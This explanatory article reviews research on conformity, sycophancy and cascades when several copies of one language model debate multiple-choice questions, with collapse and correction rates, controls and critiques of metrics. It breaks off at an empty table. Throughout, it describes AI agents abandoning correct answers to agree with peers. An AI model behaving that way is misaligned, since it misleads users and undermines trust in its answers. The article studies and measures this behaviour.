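# Conformity and sycophantic cascades among interacting copies of one AI model

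## What happens when copies of one model discuss a question?

Developers sometimes run several copies of one model and let them exchange messages, hoping that the group will catch errors a single copy would miss. But discussion can also spread errors. One copy makes a mistake, a second adopts it, and a third drops a correct answer because the other two agree. Researchers describe this problem using the terms conformity, from social psychology, and sycophancy, from earlier work on chatbots that flatter their users. Most of their evidence comes from quiz questions with known answers, because they need the answer to tell whether discussion corrected a mistake or spread it.

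### Copies and sampling

A copy, or instance, of a model is one running conversation with it. All copies use the same weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and conversations do not change them. Two copies therefore share everything the model learned in training, but they can still answer the same question differently, and neither can see the other's conversation unless software passes it on.

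Random sampling is one cause. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If the model gives a token the raw score z, its probability at temperature T is proportional to exp(z/T). At T = 1 the software samples from the model's unmodified probabilities, and as T approaches zero it picks the highest-scoring token almost every time. Each token depends on the ones before it, so one unlucky draw can change the rest of a calculation.

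Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, measured how much a model's answers vary. They gave six current models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, ten fill-in-the-blank sentences 100 times each, in fresh chats at temperature 1. In 26 of the 60 pairings of model and sentence, at least two words each appeared in 5% or more of the replies. In the other 34, at most one word did. So copies disagree on some questions but mostly give the same answer on many others, which leaves a panel of copies little to discuss on those.

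The other cause of differences between copies is context, the text a copy has read so far. A developer can give two copies different instructions or documents. Even if the developer doesn't, their contexts diverge in a discussion, because after the opening answers each copy's context marks one answer as its own and the others as someone else's.

### The debate procedure

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du et al., 2023) describes the procedure that much of the later work builds on. Each copy first answers the question alone in a separate conversation, usually writing out its reasoning. The software then pastes the other copies' answers into each conversation and asks for an updated answer that takes them into account. It repeats this exchange with the revised answers for a fixed number of rounds.

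A majority vote among the copies typically decides the group's final answer. In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) had three copies answer alone and then revise their answers over three rounds, and took the majority answer after the last round as the group's.

Du and colleagues reported gains with gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model now several generations old. They also observed that the copies tended to converge on one answer, which could be wrong.

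Part of the reason to expect discussion to help is that a majority of copies can be right more often than a single copy. If each copy is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or about 78%. If each copy is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 35% of the time. But a vote can produce the gain in the first case without any discussion.

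Discussion was supposed to improve on a plain vote. Checking a written solution is often easier than finding one, so a copy that made a mistake may recognize a sound argument from another copy. One copy with the right answer could then persuade two with wrong answers, whereas in a plain vote it could never win. For this to work, the copies must make different mistakes, because if they all make the same one, none of them will offer a sound argument. They must also move toward better arguments, not just more popular answers.

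### One question, two endings

Here is an invented question. A straight fence is 30 metres long, with a post at each end and one every 3 metres in between. How many posts does it have? The answer is 11, but it is easy to divide 30 by 3 and answer 10.

In one run copy A lists the positions (0, 3, 6 and so on up to 30) and counts 11. B and C both divide and answer 10, so a vote at this point would give the wrong answer. In the first round of revision B reads A's list, counts the positions again and switches to 11. C reads one answer of 11 and one of 10, and stays at 10. In the second round C reads 11 from both peers, recounts and switches too, so the panel votes 11.

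Another run starts with different samples. A answers 11 from a bare formula, 30 ÷ 3 + 1. B answers 11 from the list. C answers 10 and adds, fluently but wrongly, that people often count one post too many. In the first round, A reads this remark, takes its own "+ 1" to be that error, and changes its answer to 10. B stays at 11. In the second round, B sees that both peers now answer 10. Its correct list is still in its conversation, but B writes that the other two agree and adopts their answer, so the panel votes 10.

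In each run, two copies changed their answers and all the copies ended in agreement. An observer without the answer key would have to read the arguments to tell the runs apart. Researchers call the good outcome a correction (a wrong majority becomes right) and the bad outcome a collapse (a right majority becomes wrong). In 6,925 debates, Li and colleagues recorded 253 collapses as well as corrections.

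### Conformity, sycophancy, cascade and groupthink

Conformity means changing an answer to match what peers say, whatever the reason. Both C in the good run and B in the bad run conform, so conformity is not a fault in itself. Many experimenters count only harmful conformity. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026), for example, measured the share of trials in which a model switches from the answer it gave alone to the particular wrong option its peers endorse.

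Sycophancy is agreement with someone at the expense of accuracy. Most work on it concerns chatbots that echo their users' opinions, which researchers commonly trace to training that rewards agreement. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to agents that talk to each other, and defines an agent as sycophantic when it aligns excessively with the others and puts harmony ahead of its task. This is narrower than conformity because it includes a claim about why the agent agreed. In the fence example, A followed a bad argument, which is conformity without obvious sycophancy. B gave up a correct count only because the others agreed, which fits the paper's definition well.

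Real transcripts are seldom this clear. Yao and colleagues had another model, GPT-5-mini, rate whether each revision contained independent reasoning or only repeated the other agents, so their sycophancy score is only as reliable as those ratings.

A cascade is a chain in which each agent that adopts an answer makes the next more likely to adopt it. A cascade doesn't require sycophancy, since an agent can reasonably give two agreeing peers more weight than one. But in the bad run, A's "10" added no information to C's remark, so B in effect counted one mistake twice.

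Groupthink is a group's agreement on a poor answer because its members do not voice their doubts or act on them. B's unused list is a small example. If all three copies had instead divided 30 by 3 at the start and answered 10, they would have agreed on a wrong answer without groupthink or conformity, because no copy changed its answer or had a doubt to suppress. This case matters a good deal for copies of one model, because they share weights and therefore tend to make the same mistakes.

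### Two reasons to conform, and Asch's lines

Psychologists distinguish informational social influence, in which people take others' answers as evidence about what is true, from normative social influence, in which people want to fit in or avoid disapproval. Under normative influence, people may go along in public while privately disagreeing.

The psychologist Solomon Asch ran the classic experiment on conformity, which he described in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955). Seven to nine college men sat in a room and said aloud which of three lines matched a standard line in length. All but one were working for the experimenter. On 12 of the 18 trials, these accomplices unanimously named a wrong line, and the real subject, who sat near the end of the row, answered after hearing most of them. People who judge the lines without pressure err less than 1% of the time, but Asch's 123 subjects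 accepted the majority's wrong answer in 36.8% of their choices.

About a quarter of Asch's subjects never gave way, while some went with the majority nearly every time. A single opponent had little effect, two produced errors 13.6% of the time, and three produced errors 31.8% of the time. Larger majorities added little. One truthful partner cut errors to a quarter of the rate under a unanimous majority. Soffer and colleagues, citing Asch's first report of 1951, give error rates of about 32% against a unanimous majority and 5.5% with one ally. The basic effect has been replicated. FORRT's *Studies of independence and conformity*, an entry in a database of replications, lists error rates of 33% from Franzen and Mader (2023) and 35.4% from Ušto and colleagues (2019). Most of the answers (63.2% in the 1955 figures) went against the majority, though textbooks often present the experiment as proof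 that people blindly follow the group.

Both kinds of influence seem to have been at work. Some subjects told Asch that they had quickly decided that they were wrong and the others were right. Others yielded to avoid spoiling his results, or because they saw their disagreement as a personal defect they had to hide. Many suspected that the majority were "sheep" following the first responder, as in a cascade, but still went along. When Asch later let the subject write his answers while the others spoke, conformity fell, as one would expect if it came partly from the wish not to stand out. In a meta-analysis of line-judgment studies, Bond (2005) examined whether the effect of a larger majority depends on whether subjects answer in public or in private and whether they meet the majority face to face.

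It is much less clear whether a language model has anything like a wish to fit in. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou tried to separate the two influences by varying the answer that the group endorsed. After the solo phase, they gave each model a choice between words and told it that up to ten other participants had all picked the word it chose less often on its own. With ten participants, the share of replies naming that word rose by 49 percentage points when it was one of the model's own common answers, and by 30 points when the model had never written it but it meant nearly the same as the model's favourite. The share rose by 24 points for a word somewhat close in meaning to the favourite and did not rise for a word far from it.

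They call a shift toward the model's own answers informational and a shift toward words it had not written closer to normative, and they add that these labels do not mean a model experiences social pressure. That caution is right, and the labels may still overstate the normative influence. A near-synonym that never appeared in a hundred draws can still be an answer the model finds plausible. A model drawn to agreement for its own sake should also have moved at least a little toward the distant words, but none of the six moved by more than 2 points. However, ten vocabulary items in which several words fit do not show how the same models behave when one answer is plainly correct and the group names another.

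### Scripted peers and live panels

Asch's accomplices gave scripted answers, and many experiments on language models also use scripted peers. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026), a model answers alone, then answers again after reading that several peer models unanimously prefer a different option. The experimenter invents these peers and their answers, and keeps the script fixed so that every model faces the same pressure under every condition.

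With this control, the experimenter can add an ally, change the number of peers or make the peers right instead of wrong, and attribute any difference in answers to that one change. In the experiment just described, models that abandoned their answers mostly switched to the option the group had named. Peer pressure had therefore drawn them toward the group's answer, and had not just made them less confident in their own.

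Scripted peers also have limitations. The experimenter chooses the wrong answer, which may be one the model would never produce. In a same-model panel, a wrong peer answer comes from the same weights as the reader's own, so the reader could often have given it too. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou found that such answers had the strongest pull, which suggests that scripts with far-fetched errors understate how persuasive copies are to each other. Scripts can also overstate conformity. Soffer and colleagues showed each model seven peers who all gave the same wrong answer, and a test of that kind does not measure how often a real group would reach that state. A fixed script also cannot produce a cascade, because the scripted peers never read the model's reply.

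In a live panel, unlike a scripted one, the agents read and answer one another. Errors arise at the model's natural rate, come with whatever arguments the model writes for them, and can pass from copy to copy over several rounds. Li and colleagues and Yao and colleagues both ran live debates. However, experimenters cannot control which copy errs or how well it argues, and the events of interest are rare enough (the 253 collapses occurred in under 4% of the debates) that studying them takes thousands of runs. Causes are also harder to isolate. A copy that switches after reading its peers might have switched after a second look at the question alone, and the transcript does not show whether it would have.

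## How often does discussion lose a right answer, and how often does it repair a wrong one?

Comparing a panel's accuracy before and after discussion shows only the net change. If the copies repair ten answers and spoil ten others, accuracy stays the same. To separate the two, Li and colleagues sorted each debate by whether the majority was right before the copies talked and whether it was right after the last round.

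### A worked example

Three copies of GLM-4.6, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, discussed 200 multiple-choice questions with the model's reasoning mode switched off.

| | Right after discussion | Wrong after discussion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before discussion | 146 | 6 (collapses) | 152 |
| Wrong before discussion | 5 (corrections) | 43 | 48 |
| Total | 151 | 49 | 200 |

Accuracy fell only from 76.0% to 75.5% after discussion, but the majority switched between right and wrong on 11 questions. The panel lost 6 of its 152 right majorities, a collapse rate of 3.9%, and repaired 5 of its 48 wrong ones, a correction rate of 10.4%. A wrong majority was more than twice as likely to be repaired as a right one was to be lost, but accuracy still fell because the panel started with about three times as many right majorities as wrong ones.

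The same arithmetic applies to any panel. Let p be the share of questions on which the majority is right at the start, c the collapse rate and k the correction rate. Discussion then changes accuracy by

(1 − p)k − pc

and helps only if k/c is greater than p/(1 − p). For GLM-4.6, k/c was 2.6 and p/(1 − p) was 3.2. A panel that starts out right on 90% of questions needs a correction rate nine times its collapse rate just to break even. So the better a model is at answering alone, the less room discussion has to help it, and the more a small collapse rate costs.

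### The main counts

For their main count, Li and colleagues used questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning. The three copies ran at temperatures of 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0, and each saw all the current answers in every round. The researchers allowed a copy to change its answer if it found a genuine logical error in its own reasoning, and otherwise told it to defend its position.

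Six models took part in the 6,925 debates that produced the 253 collapses. The percentages in the last two columns are collapse and correction rates.

| Model | Debates | Majority right at the start | Collapses | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,003 | 50.7% | 86 (8.5%) | 98 (9.9%) |
| Phi-4-mini | 2,161 | 50.6% | 112 (10.2%) | 174 (16.3%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 2,161 | 45.3% | 50 (5.1%) | 461 (39.0%) |
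| Qwen3-8B | 200 | 28.0% | 3 (5.4%) | 71 (49.3%) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 200 | 71.5% | 1 (0.7%) | 10 (17.5%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 200 | 85.0% | 1 (0.6%) | 2 (6.7%) |

The first four are small open-weight models. In their 6,525 debates, the copies lost 251 right majorities and repaired 804 wrong ones, which raised accuracy by 8.5 points.

That ratio of three corrections to one collapse depends heavily on Qwen3-4B, which accounted for 411 of the net 553 questions gained. Llama-3.1-8B gained only 12 questions in 2,003 debates. The Qwen3-4B gain also seems to depend on poor first answers. In a later run on other MMLU-Pro questions, with the model's reasoning mode on and plenty of room to use it, the panel started at 65.6% instead of 45.3%. It collapsed on 18 of 656 right majorities and corrected 16 of 317 wrong ones, and its accuracy rose by only 0.6 points. The comparison is rough because the questions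 differ, but it looks as though a longer first attempt would have achieved much of what discussion did in the main run.

Two features of the design probably inflate the movement in both directions, from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Li and colleagues chose the question pools separately for each model, and for Phi-4-mini and several others they picked questions on which the model had often changed its answer in an earlier test. When a panel had no majority, they used the tied answer that comes first in the alphabet, a rule that settled about one in ten of the majorities in the data they could release openly. Under this rule, if three copies hold three different answers, a single change can move the "majority" from right to wrong even though no two copies agree.

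### How far models differ

Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 2.15% of its right majorities and Llama-3.1-8B lost 8.46%. Li and colleagues point out that the two models changed their answers during debate at almost the same rate, so the difference lay in what the changes led to. This illustrates why a count of changed answers is a poor measure of harm. It is weaker evidence of a difference between the two models, because Sonnet lost only 2 of 93 right majorities, with a 95% interval of 0.6% to 7.5%.

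Whether a model is commercial or open also doesn't fully explain its collapse rate. Claude Haiku 4.5 started with a right majority on 411 of 500 questions (82.2%), far more than Llama, but it lost 46 of those majorities (11.2%), which is also more than Llama lost. GPT-4o-mini lost 2.35%, while DeepSeek V4 Flash and the open model Gemma 4 31B lost none.

The study's most alarming figures are mostly an artefact of how unfinished replies were scored. Four newer Qwen models appeared to lose between 22% and 48% of their right majorities. Their replies were apparently limited to 1,024 tokens, and with reasoning mode on, most stopped before the model had stated an answer. The scoring program then used the last option letter in the unfinished text. When Li and colleagues reran the four models with reasoning off, the rates dropped to between 2.4% and 6.5%, and the number of collapses fell from 129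 to 22. These four models are not among the six that produced the 253 collapses.

A test with scripted pressure also can't show how often panels collapse. Sonnet 4.5 gave up a right answer 38.7% of the time when the experimenters replied with a single counterargument, but its panels collapsed in only about 2% of cases where the majority was right.

### When collapses begin, and what predicted them

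Of the 253 collapses, 149 (58.9%) began in the first round of discussion, meaning that the majority first went from right to wrong in that round. Another 47 began in the second round and 57 in the third, so about four in ten began after the panel had gone at least one round without losing a right majority.

Disagreement among the copies' first answers was the best predictor of which debates would collapse. Li and colleagues rated each predictor by the chance that a randomly chosen debate that collapsed gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen one that did not, where 0.5 is guessing. Initial disagreement scored 0.878 in nine runs of 200 questions each. This is unsurprising, because when all three copies start out right, none has a wrong answer to spread, and two would have to switch to a wrong answer for the vote to fail. Corrections also require disagreement, however, so it identifies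 the debates in which discussion matters without showing whether discussion will help or hurt.

To predict which models would collapse, Li and colleagues measured how readily each one changes its answer. They asked a model a question, then challenged its answer with a counterargument at one of four strengths, from a vague suggestion to a confident correction. They made each challenge twice, once alone and once with a note that most of the other experts agreed with it. A model's flip rate is the share of these eight challenges that changed its answer. The researchers compared the models' flip rates with their collapse rates using a rank correlation, which is 1 if both measures put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if the orders are reversed.

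Across 14 models the correlation was 0.86. Accuracy before discussion predicted collapse nearly as well, at −0.79, with less accurate models collapsing more often. The extra effect of the social note, which is how much more often a model gave way when told that others agreed, had a correlation of 0.02, so models that deferred more to a reported majority were no more likely to lose a right answer in a real panel.

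That last result suggests that a general readiness to change answers matters more than any special tendency to follow majorities, and the same readiness also produces corrections. The result counts against explaining collapse simply as deference to the group, but it doesn't refute that explanation. The note was a single sentence added to an argument, and in most of the challenges the opposing answer was a random wrong option, not one the model had come up with.

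These findings rest on few independent cases. Li and colleagues planned for 18 models but ended up with 14, six of them from Alibaba's Qwen family. Models from one developer share much of their training, so six Qwen models showing the same pattern are much weaker evidence than six independent models would be. The researchers therefore averaged the models within each family, which left seven data points: Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Phi and Qwen. Four of the seven consist of one model each.

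The correlation between flip rate and collapse across the seven families is 0.89, and one that strong would arise by chance only about once in 80 tries. But models that revise readily also tend to be less accurate, which could explain some of the correlation. Adjusting for initial accuracy lowers it to 0.77, a result that would arise by chance about one time in 11. When the two predictors ranked a pair of models differently, the flip rate was right in 14 cases and initial accuracy in 11. The researchers estimate that a proper test would need between 12 and 21 families.

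When the researchers extended the comparison to 11 families, the adjusted correlation was 0.60, but removing one family, Tencent's, raised it to 0.93. An estimate this sensitive to one developer can't settle much. The correlation across the 14 individual models was also sensitive, falling from 0.86 to 0.62 when the four Qwen models were rerun with reasoning off. Haiku 4.5 fits the pattern badly, with high accuracy and a high collapse rate, but it is not among the 14 because the researchers had not kept its detailed flip-rate records.

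### Which questions discussion helps with

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, compared a vote on agents' first answers with a vote after two rounds of discussion. They used three models that are now old, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Groups of three agents answered 100 questions from each of three tests: CommonSenseQA, which covers everyday knowledge; MMLU, which covers academic subjects and is the easier predecessor of MMLU-Pro; and GSM8K, which has school mathematics problems. The researchers ran every setting five times with different random seeds. The debate prompt asked each agent to use the others' reasoning "as additional advice" and give an updated answer, but did not tell it to defend its own.

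| Group | CommonSenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| 3 Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| 3 Mistral | 44.4 → 39.4 | 33.6 → 24.4 | 43.6 → 46.4 |
| 2 GPT-4o-mini, 1 Llama | 74.8 → 74.0 | 82.6 → 81.0 | 93.6 → 94.6 |
| 2 GPT-4o-mini, 1 Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |

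The figures are the percentage of questions the group's vote got right before and after discussion. Among the panels of copies, discussion lowered accuracy in six of nine cases. The weakest model lost 9 points on MMLU, while the strongest model's accuracy barely changed.

The last three rows are surprising because a stronger majority should correct a weaker member, or at least outvote it. Two Llamas with one Mistral lost 7 to 8 points on every test. Two GPT-4o-minis with one Mistral also lost points on every test, but at most 2.2, which is about the size of the random error in the measurements. Adding a weak model can clearly do harm, but there is little evidence that it does so when most of the group is clearly better. Mixing models can also help, as a group with one of each model gained 5.6 points on MMLU.

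Wynn and colleagues also followed individual agents and found that more of them changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. When they told the agents to maximise a payoff given for each correct answer, right-to-wrong changes did not become noticeably rarer, and in many cases became more common.

Discussion lowered accuracy on CommonSenseQA for all ten groups tested, but raised it on GSM8K's math problems for six of the ten. One plausible reason is that an agent can recheck a calculation, whereas a typical CommonSenseQA item asks whether a product that doesn't last has a reputation for "wearing out" or "falling apart". Agents can do little to settle that by arguing, so the number on each side may matter more.

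Logic puzzles are at the far end of this scale, because anyone can check a proposed solution against the clues. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) used puzzles in which each player is a knight, who always tells the truth, a knave, who always lies, or a spy, who may do either. Three agents each assigned every player a role independently. They then discussed the players one at a time, revising their answers after each one, and voted on each player's role separately. The teams included three copies of gpt-5-nano, three copies of gpt-4.1-mini and several mixtures of models.

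The vote got every role right in 17% of four-player puzzles before discussion and in 69% after it. With eight players, the figure rose from 3% to 36%. But the average agent had solved 35% of the four-player puzzles alone, twice as many as the initial vote. A vote taken player by player can combine roles from different solutions into an assignment that no agent proposed, so some of the improvement may come from the agents settling on one consistent solution. The procedure also allowed a stronger model, such as GPT-5, to break ties at the end. And because the agents worked through the puzzle again player by player, some of the gain may come from the extra reasoning rather than from anything a peer wrote.

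Model strength made the largest difference. Three copies of gpt-5-nano beat three copies of gpt-4.1-mini at every puzzle size. Adding a second pass through the players, changing the order of discussion or showing confidence scores made almost no difference for the weaker team. A mixed team of strong models did slightly better than three copies of gpt-5-nano.

Wu and colleagues also found that agents that began a round in a right majority were still right at the end more than 97% of the time. Agents in a wrong majority reached the right answer 34.4% of the time for gemini-2.5-flash and 30.0% for gpt-5-mini, but only 3.6% for the weaker gemini-2.5-flash-lite in one of its teams. Switches from a wrong majority to the right answer were rare, but they were the kind of change most strongly associated with a correct final answer.

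Other things being equal, final accuracy was somewhat higher on puzzles where the agents began without a clear majority. This is consistent with the MMLU-Pro results, where early disagreement predicted collapse. Li and colleagues looked only at panels whose majority was already right, and those panels had more accuracy to lose than panels with no majority.

### Reasoning modes and more capable models

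Discussion still both loses right answers and repairs wrong ones when models write out long reasoning before they answer. Li and colleagues ran 11 combinations of reasoning model and test, on open models with up to 32 billion parameters, and found collapses and corrections in every one. When they raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, from low to medium, its accuracy before discussion rose from 69.2% to 74.6%. Its collapse rate fell from 3.1% to 2.2%, its correction rate fell from 16.0% to 12.2%, and its accuracy gain from discussion shrank from 4.1 to 2.4 percentage points.

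On harder questions, discussion again changes many answers, both from right to wrong and from wrong to right. On GPQA, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, three copies of Mistral Small 4 lost 20 of 120 right majorities (a collapse rate of 17%) and repaired 21 of 78 wrong ones, so accuracy barely changed. DeepSeek V4 Flash lost 10 of 111 on the same questions and repaired 47 of 87. However, the scoring program could not find a majority answer at the start of 40 of its debates, so some of those repairs may be answers that only became readable later.

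Three copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro are the closest these studies come to a 2026 frontier panel. On 199 MMLU-Pro questions, the panel lost none of its 145 right majorities over four rounds and repaired 7 of 37 wrong ones. The true rate of losing a right majority could still be as high as 2.6%. The scoring program also couldn't read about 10% of the copies' answers, so it could have missed a loss. Three copies of Grok 4.1 Fast, a smaller model from xAI, lost one of 167 right majorities and repaired 3 of 33 wrong ones.

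Flip-rate tests have challenged some larger models with scripted counterarguments. GPT-5.4 gave up a right answer in 5.7% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 11.3% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 27.0%. These rates don't predict how often a panel collapses, since Sonnet 4.5 gave up right answers far more often than any of these models but seldom collapsed in a panel. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's tests of newer models can't be used to estimate collapse rates either, because their sentences had no single right answer.

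## Would the copies have changed their minds without talking?

Some of the collapses and corrections counted so far might have happened without any discussion, because a copy can change its answer by chance or after reconsidering it.

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, measured how often GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, changes its answers without hearing from a peer. They asked it each of the 198 GPQA questions three times in separate chats, and two answers to the same question differed 22.4% of the time. They also showed the model one of its earlier answers without the reasoning behind it. It changed 8.8% of its answers when the prompt told it to answer the question again and 16.7% when the prompt told it to reconsider the question. Neither prompt mentioned a peer, so the change in wording nearly doubled the rate of changes that had nothing to do with conformity.

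### Two controls

The simplest way to separate these causes is private revision, in which each copy is asked to revise after seeing its own previous answer but not the others'. If copies that revise privately lose as many right answers as copies that debate, peer influence probably isn't causing the losses.

A debate prompt is also much longer than a private one, and a weak model may lose track of the task in a long prompt, whatever the extra text contains. Some experimenters therefore add a noise control, in which each copy reads reasoning that other copies wrote about different questions. The difference between noise and private revision shows the effect of extra text alone, and the difference between debate and noise shows the effect of that text being about the question. The noise control isn't perfectly neutral, because a copy can pick up a useful method or layout from the solution to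 another problem.

### Ten copies of three small models

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, applied both controls to panels of ten copies. They used three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral's Ministral-3-8B. They tested the panels on GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger and less common numbers, and MMLU-Hard, their own selection of MMLU questions on physics, mathematics, formal logic, econometrics and accounting. Qwen answered 1,017 GSM-Hard problems, and every other pairing of model and test used 100 questions. They ran each setting three times.

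The copies answered alone in the first round, at a temperature of 0.4, and revised their answers in two more rounds. In the debates, each copy saw the answers of all nine peers, each with a stated confidence from 0 to 100 and up to 140 tokens of reasoning. Each copy had instructions to evaluate this reasoning carefully, bear in mind that it might be wrong, and update or keep its answer. The panel's final answer was the most common one, with ties broken in favor of the higher total stated confidence.

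| Test and model | One copy, one answer | Debate | Private revision | Unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen | 25.6 | 58.8 | 61.0 | 63.2 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral | 24.7 | 20.7 | 48.3 | 31.3 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama | 19.7 | 39.3 | 41.0 | 40.3 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen | 57.3 | 60.7 | 66.7 | 65.0 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama | 46.0 | 45.0 | 47.7 | 43.7 |

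The figures are percentages of questions answered correctly, and the last three columns give the panel's vote after the third round. Debate scored below private revision in all six rows, though both of Llama's gaps are small enough to be due to chance. Debate also scored below unrelated reasoning in five of the six rows.

Qwen's accuracy on GSM-Hard rose from 25.6% to 58.8% after debate, but copies that tried again without seeing a peer's answer did slightly better, so the gain is not evidence that debate helped. A second attempt may have helped so much partly because the first prompt limited the copies to four lines.

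Some of the gaps are less certain than the reported significance tests suggest. Bertalanič and Fortuna counted three runs on the same 100 questions as 300 separate questions, which makes the margins of error too narrow. Qwen's six-point gap on MMLU-Hard also comes largely from one run. Its debates scored 63%, 65% and 54% in the three runs, while private revision scored 68%, 64% and 68%. When Bertalanič and Fortuna repeated the experiment at temperature 0.7, debate scored slightly higher than private revision, at 61.7% against 60.0%.

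| Test and model | Agreement after debate | Agreement after private revision | Right answers lost in debate | Wrong answers repaired in debate | Tokens, debate | Tokens, private revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen | 83.5% | 73.0% | 6.9% | 18.8% | 18,240 | 5,396 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral | 42.3% | 55.2% | 70.0% | 10.7% | 23,816 | 10,707 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama | 67.6% | 46.5% | 10.9% | 8.0% | 17,809 | 5,335 |
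| MMLU-Hard, Qwen | 90.1% | 81.7% | 12.9% | 18.9% | 17,401 | 6,170 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral | 83.5% | 84.1% | 14.8% | 17.7% | 28,631 | 12,831 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama | 79.6% | 64.0% | 21.4% | 15.8% | 18,723 | 7,009 |

Agreement is the average share of the ten copies that gave the panel's most common answer. The lost and repaired columns track individual copies from one round to the next, not majorities. Interacting with peers clearly made the copies of Qwen and Llama agree more. Llama's agreement on GSM-Hard was 21 points higher after debate than after private revision, but its accuracy was no higher.

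Copies can abandon right answers without talking, so their losses in debate need to be compared with their losses when working alone. On GSM-Hard, Qwen copies lost 6.9% of their right answers in debate, 6.2% in private revision and 7.1% after reading unrelated reasoning. Debate therefore added almost nothing to the losses in that setting.

Debate used between 2.2 and 3.4 times as many tokens as private revision, and nearly all the extra tokens were text the copies had to read. Bertalanič and Fortuna also gave a single copy ten times the usual output limit and told it to check its work. On MMLU-Hard, one copy of Qwen used 619 tokens this way and reached 66.7%, the same accuracy as ten copies revising privately. On GSM-Hard it reached only 43.5%, far below debate, so a single long attempt isn't a general substitute.

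### Does 85.5% measure conformity?

*The Cost of Consensus* reports a "modal sycophancy rate" of up to 85.5%, for Qwen on MMLU-Hard. Bertalanič and Fortuna describe this rate as the probability that a copy abandons its own reasoning to adopt the most common answer among its peers. But in the captions for two follow-up experiments, they define it as the share of all agents whose answer matches the most common one, and they compare those results with the main ones. So the 85.5% very probably includes copies that held the popular answer from the start. By that definition, if nine of ten copies begin with the same answer and nobody changes, the rate is 90%.

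Other figures support this reading. In the average Qwen panel on MMLU-Hard, 87.2% of the copies gave the same answer before the debate, and 90.1% did after it. In a trial with Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode, the rate reached 97.4% in a round when only 2.2% of the copies changed their answers. The rate also includes copies that moved from a wrong answer to a right one, which is the purpose of debate.

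Comparing agreement before and after revision gives a better idea of how peers affected it. On GSM-Hard, agreement among Qwen's copies rose from 58.4% to 83.5% in debate, but it also rose to 73.0% in private revision, so more than half of the convergence happened without any contact. On MMLU-Hard, agreement fell from 87.2% to 81.7% in private revision but rose in debate.

A similar problem affects the "oracle gap", the difference between how often at least one copy has the right answer and how often the vote is right. Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute this gap largely to sycophancy. On MMLU-Hard, however, the gap was larger among copies that never read each other than among copies that did (21.0 points against 13.7 for Qwen, and 41.7 against 24.3 for Llama). When ten copies scatter their answers over four options, at least one will often be right by luck, and a vote can't be expected to pick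 out that answer.

### Why did Ministral fall to 20.7%?

Ministral's panel was right on 27.7% of GSM-Hard problems when it voted before any exchange, and on 20.7% after the debate. It was right on 48.3% when the copies revised their answers privately, and on 31.3% when they saw unrelated reasoning. Accuracy was therefore 28 points lower after debate than after private revision, and 17 points lower even when the extra text had nothing to do with the problem.

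Truncated replies may account for some of the gap between debate and private revision, as they did in Ministral's first results on MMLU-Hard. With a limit of 350 tokens per reply, 82.2% of its last-round replies in debate ended before stating an answer, and debate scored 40.7% against 67.0% for private revision. When Bertalanič and Fortuna raised the limit to 1,024 tokens, every reply contained a readable answer and the gap shrank from 26.3 points to 3.3.

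They kept the 350-token limit on GSM-Hard, and the token counts suggest that truncation was still a problem there, even though at most 0.9% of replies lacked a readable answer. Ministral wrote 3,384 tokens per problem in debate. That total appears to cover only the ten replies of the last round, because a single first answer used 760 tokens including its prompt, and thirty replies would not fit into the 10,707 tokens listed for private revision. If so, replies averaged 338 tokens, and at least three-quarters of them came within 50 tokens of the limit.

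Many replies probably stopped in the middle of a calculation. A scoring program may still find a number in an unfinished calculation, which would explain why so few replies counted as unreadable. This is an inference from the token counts, and Bertalanič and Fortuna don't report it. A rerun with the larger limit would test it. Until then, the 20.7% figure and the accompanying 70% rate of lost right answers are poor evidence of peer influence.

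### Sorting changes by cause

Hao and colleagues' definition of conformity accounts for answers that a copy changes without seeing its peers. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions at temperature 0 and still disagreed on 1,048 of them. Complete data for 1,040 of these gave 5,200 copy-question pairs. Each copy then revised the same first answer in three separate chats. In one it saw nothing from its peers, in another it saw only their answers, and in the third it saw their answers and reasoning.

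| What the copy did | Cases | Share | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
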